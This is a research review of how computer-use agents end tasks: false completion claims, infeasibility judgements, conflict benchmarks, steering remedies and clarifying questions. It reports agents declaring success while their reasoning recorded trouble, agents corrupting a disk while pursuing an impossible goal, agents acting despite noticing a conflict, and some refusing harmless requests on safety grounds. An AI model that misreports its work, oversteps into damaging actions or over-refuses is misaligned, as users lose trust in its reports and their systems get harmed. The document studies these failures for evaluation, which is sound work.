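Of the 331 completion claims, 267 were true, which gives a precision of 80.7% and a premature termination rate of 19.3%. Of the 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended in a claim of success. Six of the other seven ran out of steps, and the model provider's content filter stopped the seventh. No run ended with the agent declaring failure. The 23 solved tasks without a completion claim probably include the 20 infeasible tasks that the preliminary check correctly refused, because refusing an infeasible task counts as solving it and ends the run at once.

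A precision of 80.7% is only slightly higher than the agent's success rate. Excluding the 20 refusals, the agent succeeded in 270 of the remaining 341 runs, or 79.2%. A user learns almost nothing from hearing the agent declare a task done, because it does so at the end of nearly every run.

The number of steps an agent has taken is a better guide to whether its claim to be done is right. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than fifty steps. Hard tasks take longer, so some of this gap would exist however the agent decided that it was done. Tasks that span several applications made up about a quarter of the benchmark and produced 27 of the 64 false claims.

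Thirteen tasks earned partial credit, so some of the false claims were about work that was largely complete. One of the 71 failures came from a crash in the benchmark's scoring script. Seven of the false claims were on infeasible tasks that the preliminary check had let through, so they don't count as premature stopping.

### Why the agent never declared failure

The agent had an action called `fail` but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent's own report is a poor signal of failure, and the table supports this. The fact that the agent never used `fail` is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the prompt gave the model little reason to use the action.

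One passage of the prompt tells the agent to call `fail` as soon as it thinks a task is infeasible. A later passage reserves `fail` for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and tells the agent not to question the earlier judgment that the task is feasible. The prompt allows `done` only after the agent has completed every item in its plan. An agent that can't complete a feasible task therefore has no permitted way to end the run. It can continue until the budget runs out or declare the task done anyway. Most benchmarks give both a score of zero, the same score the agent would get for admitting that it had failed.

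The prompt doesn't fully explain the false completions. An agent with no better option than `done` could still have written in its closing message that part of the work was missing, but in 61 of the 64 false completions the agent acknowledged no obstacle. The robot agents in *CodeActionBench* could report failure more easily, because their `done` call has a yes-or-no field for success and their instructions tell them to call it when they can't proceed. Under those conditions, GPT-6 Astra admitted 70% of its failures. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison can't settle how much the prompt matters, but it makes the prompt a plausible part of the explanation.

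The study also covers a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model that ran on the same 361 tasks with the same budget.

| | Agent built on qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| True claims | 267 | 96 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| Precision of claims | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Recorded declarations of failure | 0 | 142 |

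When UI-TARS, the weaker agent, claimed to have completed a task, it was wrong more than half the time. Its claims were still more informative than the stronger agent's, because it had solved 45% of the tasks it claimed to have completed, compared with 31% of all tasks. When it made no claim, it had solved only 17 of 147 tasks (12%).

The last row probably shows that the weaker agent ran out of steps more often, rather than that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, as Kumar and colleagues suggested. Only five runs ended with neither a completion claim (214 runs) nor a declaration of failure (142 runs). Yet 147 runs reached the limit of 100 steps, so at least 142 of them must have ended in a declaration on the last permitted step. A model is unlikely to give up on exactly its hundredth step so many times. It is more likely that the harness recorded a failure automatically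 when the steps ran out, as some harnesses do.

Of the same runs, 147 by UI-TARS reached the limit, and 15 of these had solved the task, an overdue termination rate of about 10%. The weaker agent's premature termination rate was 55%. False completion was the more common error for both agents, and neither agent's claim of completion could replace a check of the result.

### Admitting trouble, then declaring success

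The user normally sees the agent's closing message but not its earlier reasoning, and the two can disagree. Kumar and colleagues reproduce reasoning from six failed runs, in five of which the agent declared the task done and scored zero.

In one browser task, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and declared success after 31 steps. In an image-editing task, it suspected that it was repeatedly toggling the same checkboxes, and declared success at step 98. In a task on the operating system's settings and files, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but then declared it done. The prompt may explain that last case. On four of the seven infeasible tasks that got past the preliminary check, the agent correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, but then deferred to the check.

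To see how common such remarks were, the team searched the reasoning for sixteen phrase patterns fixed in advance, such as "not working", "try again" and "going in circles". At least one appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%) and in 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%). Failed runs contained 25.6 such remarks on average, and successful runs 3.5. Failed runs were also longer, but they still had more remarks per ten model calls, 3.47 against 1.06 in successful runs.

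These counts don't establish that the agent knew its claim was false. Agents often get past obstacles, which is why nearly half of the successful runs contain such remarks. Some of the phrases, such as "instead of", are also harmless. An agent may write that it is going in circles, try something else and sincerely conclude that the new attempt worked. This agent also kept only its five most recent images, so it had a short record to judge from. The team found no evidence of strategic deception. Either way, the user received a closing message that left out the doubts recorded in the log.

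Other false claims of success come after short runs with little repetition and no sign of trouble. The agent tended to make these claims confidently, especially in browser and document tasks.

In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about style and included deletions that the scoring script penalised. The result would have scored 0.29. When the researchers supplied content that matched what the script expected, the same agent scored 0.99 in 32 steps. To catch the problem, the agent would have had to compare the document with the request or ask what the user meant. Looking more carefully at the screen would not have helped, because the screen matched the plan.

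The harness in this study accepted every completion claim without checking it. Some other harnesses use a verifier to check the claim before the run ends. A verifier can catch a missing file more easily than a misunderstood request.

### Stopping one click short

Many tasks take effect only when the agent performs one action, such as "Save", "Send" or "Place order". If the agent omits it, the screen can still look almost exactly as it would if the task had succeeded.

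*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take the final action that completes a task, such as submitting an order. It has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. For each task, a person first completed the whole procedure and marked the network request that would finalize it. When an agent sends that request, the browser intercepts it, so no real order goes out, and the benchmark records what the agent tried to submit. An agent that stops before attempting the final action normally fails, even if it filled in the forms well.

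Of the eight models tested on ClawBench, all since replaced by newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. According to 新浪科技's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, a large share of the failed runs for six of the models ended on the final confirmation page with nothing submitted.

In one run, GPT-5.4 was asked to order a Big Mac and 20 chicken nuggets on the delivery site DoorDash. It found the restaurant, put food in the cart, declared both items correct and ended the run without placing the order. Even if the cart was correct, the agent had checked the wrong thing, because the task was to order the food.

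GPT-5.4 also tended to stop early. It ended 85 of the 153 runs on its own initiative and averaged 13 tool calls per task, compared with 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some of these runs it simply gave up. On a long insurance form, for instance, it quit without taking any action, while Qwen 3.5 worked through about 40 screens and submitted the form.

Stopping at the last page isn't always a false completion. Zhang and colleagues also observed agents refusing harmless but consequential requests on safety grounds, and an agent may hold back from a purchase for similar reasons. If it stops at the checkout and tells the user that the order awaits approval, its report is honest and the user can finish the job, whereas saying that the order is on its way would be a false completion. The benchmark's success rate counts both as failures, so the number of runs that end on the confirmation page is only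 an upper limit on false completions there.

The verdicts are reasonably reliable. A model judged each run by comparing it with the human's, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. The reviewers passed slightly more of each model's runs than the judge model did, but not enough to change the overall findings.

In another study, the company Decodo ranked 45 agents and examined claims made by the companies selling them. Press coverage of the study in the summer of 2026 could easily be mistaken for evidence of false completion, because the headline of TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* went on to say that the agents themselves claimed they could do them. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, Decodo scored how clearly each vendor documented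 ten functions, then tried out selected claims on real tasks. In The Next Web, Decodo reports that most of the handful of bold claims it tested did not hold up.

The ranking therefore doesn't show how often agents wrongly declared a task done. Its purchases category had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of 2, and agents often completed part of a purchase but not the final step. This agrees with ClawBench, but it is weak support because the score partly reflects what vendors wrote in their documentation.

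### When the user can't check at a glance

A sighted user can catch many false completions by looking at the screen. A blind user with a screen reader, which voices the interface one element at a time, has to search for the result. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which eight blind people used an agent built on GPT-5 for their ordinary work in 12 Windows applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs. They issued 1,258 commands. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, and four annotators judged every run.

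GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, and the other models between 37.9% and 48.5%. In about a third of each model's attempts, the agent carried out at least one necessary step but did not finish the task. In such attempts, GPT-5 completed an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before going wrong.

Among the partly completed attempts, 19.1% (410 of 2,148) contained a termination failure, as did 17.6% of GPT-5's (76 of 431). The category covers agents that stopped too early, continued without changing anything, or repeated an action that had stopped helping, so these figures can't be split into false completions and overpersistence. They also exclude attempts that looped without any valid progress, because the annotators classed those as complete failures.

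In one of these runs, a participant asked for a new sheet in Excel. The agent created it, which completed the task, but did not declare the task done. It kept activating the new-sheet control and filled the workbook with sheets the participant had not asked for.

The opposite error came up in Word, when a participant asked the agent to save a file as a PDF. The agent found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final "Save" button. The researchers treat this as a problem distinct from navigation, but they give no separate rate for it.

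Agents also omitted parts of a request. When a participant asked for Arial at size 14, an agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. These failures appeared in 22.4% of the partly completed attempts, slightly more often than termination failures. The page looks plausible afterwards, and an agent that checks only whether the formatting changed will miss the error.

These rates come from tasks the participants chose to delegate. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying types of task that had failed before, so the figures don't cover everything they might have wanted done. Along with each screenshot, the agents received a structured list of the controls on the screen, which an agent working from images alone would lack.

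Extra sheets in a workbook are easy to see along the bottom of the Excel window, but a screen reader user finds them one tab at a time, and only if there is some reason to look. A PDF the agent never saved is even harder to notice, and a user who trusts the agent may learn of it only when trying to attach the file to an email.

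## Declaring a task infeasible

An agent can show that a task is done with evidence of one result, such as a file in a folder. Showing that a task is infeasible is harder, because the agent needs evidence that no series of actions would produce the result. Sometimes one screenshot is enough, as when the user asks for a red button and every button on the screen is blue. More often, the agent has only failed to find something, and a setting that is missing from one menu may be in another.

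### Reasons a task can't be done

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The program has no such feature | Turn on an option that the program dropped years ago | The program's menus and documentation |
| The information or file is absent | Find the phone number of a shop whose website doesn't list one | A search of every place where it could be |
| The account lacks permission | Change a customer's record from an account that can edit only products | An access error, or a control that stays disabled |
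| The instruction contradicts itself | Click "Delete" in order to save a file | The instruction alone |
| The instruction rests on a false premise about the screen | Add the second product to the cart when the page shows only one | The screenshot, if nothing is hidden below or behind what it shows |

In the web benchmark *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), some tasks are impossible because a necessary function, piece of information or permission is missing. The idea of including impossible tasks came from reading tests with questions the text can't answer. According to Epoch AI, the impossible tasks in OSWorld typically require a feature the application lacks. Later benchmarks have added tasks with contradictory instructions or false premises.

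The user needs to know why a task is infeasible because the remedy depends on the reason. A user without permission can ask an administrator, while one who wants a missing feature needs another program. If the instruction rests on a false premise, the user may only have to correct one word. An action such as `FAIL` has no field for the reason, so the agent has to give it in the closing message.

An agent may also refuse a task that it could carry out, because the result would be harmful. A refusal is a judgement about what the agent ought to do, whereas infeasibility depends on what the software and data allow. A harness with a single `FAIL` action records both in the same way. Some requests fall between the two. If a user asks the agent to switch off the firewall to make the computer more secure, the agent can do it, but the computer will be less secure. The agent should point this out before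 changing anything.

Infeasible tasks are hardest to distinguish from tasks the agent hasn't yet found a way to do. One WebArena task asks for the best-selling product of 2022. The home page of the shop's management system lists best sellers, but only from recent purchases. The 2022 figures are in a report that the user has to generate from another menu. GPT-4 answered from the home page. A more cautious agent might have noticed that the list was too recent and wrongly concluded that the site had no figures for 2022. A useful declaration therefore lists the places the agent checked, so that the user can spot any it missed.

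A task can also be impossible to pass even when an agent can do what it asks. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task that asks for the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The scoring script looks for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code, so if the site were redesigned, an agent that found the right hotel would still fail.

### The effect of one sentence in a prompt

In WebArena, an agent ends its run with a `stop` action, which can include an answer. In the 2023 experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with and without a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. They call this sentence the unachievable hint. The agents read a text version of each page and could take up to 30 steps.

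With the hint, GPT-4 wrongly classified 54.9% of the feasible tasks as impossible. When Zhou and colleagues removed the hint, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a benchmark of 36 infeasible and 776 feasible tasks. The counts are for the versions of both models that reasoned step by step.

| | GPT-4 with the hint | GPT-4 without it | GPT-3.5 with the hint | GPT-3.5 without it |
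|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible tasks recognised, of 36 | 28 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| Feasible tasks solved, of 776 | 67 | 101 | 50 | 47 |
| Total, of 812 | 95 | 117 | 71 | 50 |

With the hint, GPT-4 recognised 12 more infeasible tasks but completed 34 fewer feasible ones. GPT-3.5 recognised 18 more infeasible tasks and completed almost the same number of feasible ones. Without the hint, GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps, so permission to stop ended fewer attempts that would have succeeded.

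By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 with the hint declared about 454 tasks impossible, of which about 426 were feasible and 28 were infeasible, so it was right about 6% of the time. Since 4.4% of all the tasks were infeasible, a task it declared impossible was only slightly more likely to be infeasible than one picked at random.

Removing the hint nevertheless raised the number of feasible tasks GPT-4 solved by only 34. GPT-4 would have failed most of the tasks it abandoned even if it had kept trying, so giving up lowered its score only slightly. The same habit would lower a stronger agent's score much more. If GPT-4 had been able to solve 80% of the tasks it abandoned, it would have missed about 340 solvable tasks by giving up.

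People who worked from largely the same guidelines, including the hint, recognised every infeasible task in a sample of 170 and solved 77.3% of the feasible ones. The hint therefore doesn't force a trade-off between recognising infeasible tasks and solving feasible ones. GPT-4 was poor at telling impossible tasks from difficult ones, and the hint let it act on that poor judgement.

### Instructions that conflict with themselves or with the screen

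Tests from 2026 mostly find the opposite error, where agents act on instructions they should question. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) present ConflictGUI, a benchmark of phone screenshots and single-step instructions, in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* They began with 2,364 ordinary instructions from three Android datasets, each with a screenshot and the correct action. Two AI models, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rewrote instructions so that each contained exactly one conflict, and added a sentence explaining why the agent should stop.

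Both versions use the same screenshot, but one has a valid instruction and the other a conflicting one. An agent that stops too readily fails the valid version, and an agent that always acts fails the conflicting one.

Two annotators checked every conflict. Of the self-contradictory instructions, they discarded 3.9%, and another 16.0% needed revision. Of the instructions that conflicted with the screen, they discarded 1.8%, and another 11.4% needed revision. This left 1,122 self-contradictory instructions, such as one to click the Outlook icon without touching the screen, and 1,174 that conflicted with the screen, such as a request for an item under $500 when the only item on the page costs $842.03.

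Huang and colleagues tested ten agents. Given valid instructions, the agents chose the right action 60% to 84% of the time, although a click could land some distance from its target and still count. Given conflicting instructions, an agent succeeded only if it ended the run with a failure status. Seven of the ten did so in fewer than 10% of cases for each of the two kinds of conflict.

Huang and colleagues then added a feasibility prompt that tells the agent to check that the instruction makes sense and matches the screen, and to end the run as a failure if it doesn't. The table shows success rates with and without this prompt.

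| Agent | Valid instructions | Self-contradictory instructions | Instructions that conflict with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% → 76.2% | 4.4% → 50.6% | 1.1% → 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% → 67.2% | 31.5% → 58.5% | 11.5% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% → 76.6% | 9.4% → 47.0% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% → 77.2% | 5.2% → 23.8% | 5.0% → 23.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% → 73.8% | 0.9% → 2.2% | 2.0% → 4.0% |

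GPT-5 could evidently detect about half of the conflicts, but it rarely used this ability until the prompt told it to. UI-Venus, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, hardly responded to this instruction. Huang and colleagues suggest that such training emphasises predicting the next executable action, which may make it harder for the model to do nothing.

The feasibility prompt did not lower GPT-5's success on valid instructions, whereas WebArena's hint made GPT-4 fail a third of the feasible tasks it could otherwise solve. GPT-5 is a much better model, but it also had an easier judgement to make. In ConflictGUI, the evidence that a task is infeasible is in the instruction or on the screen, and the prompt directs the agent to look for a specific contradiction. With WebArena's hint, the agent had to decide whether it believed the task was impossible, and an agent that has just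 failed to find a page can easily come to believe that.

The low scores are also partly due to a strict definition of the right answer. One instruction asks the agent to click the red icon of the app Aqua Mail, but the icon is blue. A helpful assistant would probably click it anyway, since the name identifies the app and opening it does no harm, but ConflictGUI counts this as a failure. A written reply can replace the termination action only if it contains a phrase such as "cannot find" or "not visible", so an agent that asked "Did you mean the blue one?" would also fail. Stopping is much more clearly right when an instruction asks the agent to click "Delete" to save a file.

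### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Huang and colleagues found two patterns in the failures. In premise-blind execution, the agent never checks whether the instruction makes sense. For example, when told to click the back arrow to reply to an email, it clicks the back arrow. In an awareness-action mismatch, the agent notices the problem but acts anyway. One agent was told to choose a 1024 × 1024 canvas in the drawing app Sketchar. It noted that no canvas on the list had that label, but picked the square one, which was 1920 × 1920.

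A prompt that tells the agent to check addresses the first pattern, but it may not help an agent that already sees the problem. Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called ConflictGuard, which combines the feasibility prompt with activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or word fragment. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state while the model runs, to push the output in a chosen direction.

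The preparation happens once for each model and doesn't retrain it.

1. Huang and colleagues give the model 300 pairs of valid and conflicting instructions for each kind of conflict, and record the hidden state just before the model begins its answer. They subtract the state for the valid instruction from the state for the conflicting one. The main direction in which these differences vary, which they find by principal component analysis, becomes the conflict direction *d*. Each kind of conflict has its own.
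2. They give the model valid instructions with two ready-made answers. One calls the instruction contradictory and ends the run, and the other calls it valid and clicks. The main direction of difference between the hidden states for these answers becomes the stopping direction *v*.

When the agent is working, ConflictGuard takes three more steps.

3. The feasibility prompt asks the agent to check the instruction against common sense and the screen.
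4. The program compares the current hidden state *h* with each conflict direction, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. If cos(*h*, *d*) exceeds a threshold for either kind of conflict, a gate opens. The threshold is 0.10 for three of the five models.
5. While the gate is open, the program replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* in a band of the model's layers, where α sets the strength of the push. While it is closed, the program adds nothing.

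Huang and colleagues tried ConflictGuard on five open models. Correct stopping rose from an average of 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on valid instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. Results for the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, show how much the two parts depend on each other.

| Qwen3-VL-32B | Valid | Self-contradictory | Conflicts with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
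| Prompt only | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Steering only | 77.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

The prompt probably makes the conflict easier for the gate to detect in the hidden state. In a smaller model of the same family, the differences between valid and conflicting inputs lined up more closely along one direction when the prompt was present.

The gate, which decides when to steer the model, matters as much as the steering itself. When Huang and colleagues removed it and steered on every input, success on valid instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS. WebArena's hint had a similar effect on GPT-4, since a general push towards stopping makes an agent stop on tasks it could do. Steering too strongly can also garble the action so that the harness can't read it. When the team steered too many layers, one model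 repeated that the request was contradictory until its answer broke off.

ConflictGuard needs access to the model's hidden states, so it works only when the weights are available. A company that builds an agent on GPT-5 or Claude through the provider's service can use the prompt but not the steering.

### Conflicts that appear partway through a task

Each case in ConflictGUI is a single decision about one screenshot. The agent never has to judge whether it has looked in enough places, which is the main difficulty in declaring an ordinary task infeasible.

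Single-step tests also don't show how false alarms add up over a long task. If an agent had a 1% chance of wrongly ending its run at each step, independent of the other steps, about 40% of its 50-step runs would end early. Some of ConflictGuard's average loss of 2.6 points on valid instructions may come from wrong stops, so a loss that is small for one step could matter more over a long task.

In one example that Huang and colleagues present as a success, the agent has to click the "Returns Accepted" option in a shopping app, but a dialog asking whether to reset the search filters covers the page. Without ConflictGuard, the agent tries to click the option behind the dialog. With ConflictGuard, the agent reasons that it should first close the dialog by clicking "Cancel", but then ends the run as a failure. In a real task this would be a false declaration of infeasibility, because clicking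 "Cancel" would uncover the option.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small multi-step test on Qwen3-VL-8B, with 50 feasible tasks and 50 in which the conflict appeared only after several steps. The Sketchar task was of this kind, since the agent had to reach the list of canvas sizes before it could see that the right one was missing. The model stopped correctly on 1 of the 50 conflict tasks by default, 6 with the prompt and 18 with ConflictGuard. Judging by the published averages, success on the feasible tasks fell only slightly, from about 50% to 48%.

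Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on the multi-step conflicts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the same model on 3,200 examples, and its overall score on single steps was almost the same as ConflictGuard's, 69.9% against 70.5%. On the multi-step conflicts it got 1 of 50 right, no better than the model before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to recognise conflicting instructions like those in its training data, but this didn't carry over to conflicts that emerged during a task.

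### Pressing on with an impossible goal

An agent that doesn't recognise an impossible task can cause damage as well as waste steps. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked agents to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, a section of disk that the system uses as extra memory, on a machine with a 54 GB disk. After failing in the graphical interface, some agents turned to command-line tools that edit the disk's layout. In some runs this corrupted the partition table, and the virtual machine could no longer start.

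Shayegani and colleagues use the term blind goal-directedness for an agent's tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks that run on OSWorld's virtual machines. Thirty involve contradictory or infeasible goals, such as finding a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. Another 30 are ambiguous, and in the remaining 30 the harm is apparent only from context, for example when a file the agent has to post contains a threat.

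The team tested nine models, all of which now have successors, with a limit of 15 steps. One of the nine, o4-mini, also judged all the runs, deciding from each agent's reasoning and actions whether it had blindly pursued the goal. Besides the default prompt, the team tried a contextual prompt, which told agents to consider things such as safety and feasibility, and a reflective prompt, which also told them to pause and think before each step.

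| Prompt | Blind pursuit, all 90 tasks | Blind pursuit, contradictory or infeasible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Contextual | 65.2% | 68.1% |
| Reflective | 61.4% | 65.2% |

Shayegani and colleagues tried candidate tasks on several agents and kept only those that reliably provoked the behaviour. This selection partly explains the high rates, so they don't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

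The judge was also stricter than people on contradictory and infeasible goals. The team compared its verdicts with human ones on 16 GPT-4.1 runs, and the published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 10 of them and the human annotators 7. In some of the disputed runs, the agent started on an impossible task, for example by opening an image that it had to crop to negative dimensions, and stopped when it noticed the problem. The human annotators accepted this, but the judge flagged the agent for not noticing the contradiction sooner. The human standard seems fairer, since opening an image does no harm. The true rate of blind pursuit on these goals is therefore probably lower than 87.4%, though 16 runs from one model aren't enough to tell by how much.

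The effect of prompting varied widely between models. On contradictory and infeasible goals, the reflective prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 70.0% to 13.3%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 96.6% to 83.3%. The average of 65.2% is therefore a poor estimate for either model.

Shayegani and colleagues read the runs of three agents across all 90 tasks to find out whether agents fail to notice the problem or notice it and carry on.

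| Agent | Runs with blind pursuit | Problem not recognised | Problem recognised, agent continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 67 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 78 | 67 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 52 | 7 |

In almost nine in ten of these runs, the agent failed to notice the problem, which supports remedies that make it look for evidence before it acts. The rest resemble the awareness-action mismatch in ConflictGUI. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 described the 20,000 GB partition as unsafe and unrealistic but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

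BLIND-ACT accepts more than one response to an impossible request. When a user who is expecting guests asks for the air conditioning to be set to 160°F, an agent that sets it to 70°F instead counts as behaving safely. ConflictGUI would fail an agent for this substitution. An agent is often most useful when it makes a sensible substitution and tells the user, but if it doesn't tell them, the user will believe that it followed the instruction. Neither benchmark's main score distinguishes these two cases.

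### Scoring well by giving up

When a benchmark reports a score on impossible tasks alone, the least capable agent can score highest. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 181 tasks based on the work of 16 occupations, most of which involve several Windows programs. The published rates imply that 12 of the tasks are infeasible. In one, the agent has to download a configuration file from a project page whose address includes "nonexistent_user_2024" and "missing_project", which is a clearer hint that the request can't succeed than most users would give.

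GPT-5.2 was the best general model at recognising infeasible tasks. It recognised 3 of 12 (25%) when numbered boxes marked the elements on the screen, but solved almost none of the feasible tasks with the same input. A specialised agent from the automation company UiPath recognised half of the infeasible tasks, but solved only 3% of the simplest feasible ones and none of those that required several programs. Li and colleagues attribute its high score on infeasible tasks to its tendency to deem tasks incomplete.

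Gemini 3 Flash, the best model with an overall score of 20.4%, recognised 2 of the 12 infeasible tasks, and none when it received only screenshots. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two is weak evidence of which model judges feasibility better. A high score on infeasible tasks also doesn't show good judgement unless the same agent rarely gives up on feasible ones. Li and colleagues give success rates on the feasible tasks, but these don't show how many failures came from giving up.

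Some of WindowsWorld's infeasible tasks are impossible only because the site requires a login. In ordinary use, the agent could hand control to a user who has an account, so it should declare these tasks infeasible only when nobody is available to sign in.

### Checking before the first click

In most of these tests, one agent both carries out the task and decides whether it is possible. Kumar and colleagues separated the two jobs by adding a check, which they call the feasibility gate, that runs before their agent starts. The gate can inspect windows, read files, run commands that report on the system and search the web, but it can't alter anything. If it doesn't refuse the task, it passes a file of verified facts about the machine to the model that plans the task.

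The gate refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks among the 361 from OSWorld-Verified, and none of the 334 feasible ones. By a standard rule of thumb, no errors in 334 cases is consistent with a true rate of false refusals of up to about 0.9%. The gate was still far more accurate than GPT-4 with WebArena's hint, which recognised a similar share of the infeasible tasks (about 78%, against the gate's 74%) but wrongly gave up on more than half of the feasible ones.

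Models improved during the three years between the two experiments, so the gate's design can't explain all of the difference in results. The gate does remove one common source of error. An agent may conclude mid-run that a task is impossible because its own clicks keep missing, whereas the gate's decision comes before any clicks can miss.

The seven infeasible tasks that passed the gate all ended in false completion, in some cases because the agent deferred to the gate against its own reasoning. A pass deserves less trust than a refusal, because a refusal can rest on evidence, such as documentation showing that a feature no longer exists, while a pass may only mean that the gate found nothing wrong in the time it spent looking. A harness could let the agent overturn a pass when it finds new evidence, though this would bring back some of the risk of the agent giving up early on hard tasks.

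Kumar and colleagues also built a risk score using only what the harness had recorded before the first action, such as the gate's token use and the time it took. In a random pair of one failed and one solved task, the failed task had the higher score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is too weak to stop a run on its own, but it could mark some runs for closer checking.

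A gate like this suits OSWorld, where documentation and menus can often show in advance that a program lacks a feature. It works less well when a task asks for information that isn't there. To establish that a shop's website lists no phone number, the gate would have to search the site, which is most of the task. It also can't catch a task that becomes infeasible during the run, for example when the last seat on a flight sells while the agent is filling in the passenger's name.

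## Asking the user a question

If the last seat on a flight sells while an agent is filling in the booking form, the agent can declare the task infeasible or ask whether the user would take a later flight. Asking pauses the run until the user replies, but doesn't end it.

The reply arrives as text, so the agent still has to turn it into clicks. A reply such as "the cheaper one" only helps if the agent can tell which item on the screen is cheaper. The agent's last screenshot also dates from before the question, and a session can expire or a price can change if the user replies late. A well-designed harness would take a new screenshot when the reply arrives, before the model chooses its next action.

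### Reasons to ask

| Reason | Example | What the agent lacks | What a useful question contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Book me a flight to Seattle", with no date | A fact that the user left out | The missing detail |
| Several options fit, and the user would care which | Four sparkling waters share the lowest price | A preference, which the user may not have formed yet | The options and how they differ |
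| The screen is not what the agent expected | A pop-up covers the page, or the connection drops | A decision about how to proceed | What is on the screen and a suggested next step |

An agent can notice that a request lacks a date before its first click, but it discovers that a shop sells four sparkling waters only after searching there. An unexpected screen can appear at any time, though it is usually the weakest reason to ask the user, since an agent can close most pop-ups itself.

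Agents also ask for approval of purchases and for help with logins, though a login calls for a handoff rather than a typed reply.

### Classifying the screen before acting

In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide at every step whether to act or ask the user.

1. The model receives the instruction and the current screenshot. It labels the scene as normal or as one of four kinds of trouble: missing information, multiple choices, an environmental anomaly such as a crash or pop-up, or a sensitive action such as granting access to the user's location.
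2. If the scene is normal, the model must output an ordinary action, which the harness executes.
3. If the scene is one of the four kinds of trouble, the model must output a question, and the user replies.
4. The model runs again on the same screenshot, now with the question and the reply. This time it must output an ordinary action, because the rules forbid a second question.
5. The harness executes the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

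The ban on a second question prevents the agent from questioning the user repeatedly about one screen. But if the user replies "the usual one" and the agent doesn't know which one that is, it has to guess. The ban applies to each screen separately, so a 20-screen task could still produce 20 questions. The model also reuses the old screenshot in step 4, so if the user replies slowly, it could act on a screen that has changed.

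Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, desktops, websites and tablets for training and testing. About 60% of them show some kind of problem. Annotators wrote the correct action for each screenshot and, where there was a problem, the question the agent should ask and the user's answer.

The team split each example in two. One half teaches the model to output the type of scene and the question, given the instruction and screenshot. The other half adds the question and answer to the input and teaches the model to output the right action. A model with 7 billion parameters chose the right action in 57.2% of test scenes when the two halves of each example came one after the other in training, and in 41.2% when the team shuffled all the halves together. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the difference was under three percentage points.

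Training then continued with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model produces several outputs for the same input, a program scores each one, and training makes the outputs that score above the group's average more likely. Half of the score depends on naming the right type of scene and asking the right question, and the other half depends on the action.

Wu and colleagues compared the result with 13 existing agents and models. The table gives the share of correct actions. The published percentages imply that there were 187 test scenes, divided as the table shows.

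| Type of scene (number in the test) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, untrained | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, best baseline | VeriOS 32B, before reinforcement learning | VeriOS 32B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choices (42) | 9.5% | 16.7% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Missing information (14) | 14.3% | 21.4% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| Environmental anomaly (22) | 36.4% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action (27) | 77.8% | 77.8% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
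| Normal (82) | 61.0% | 72.0% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
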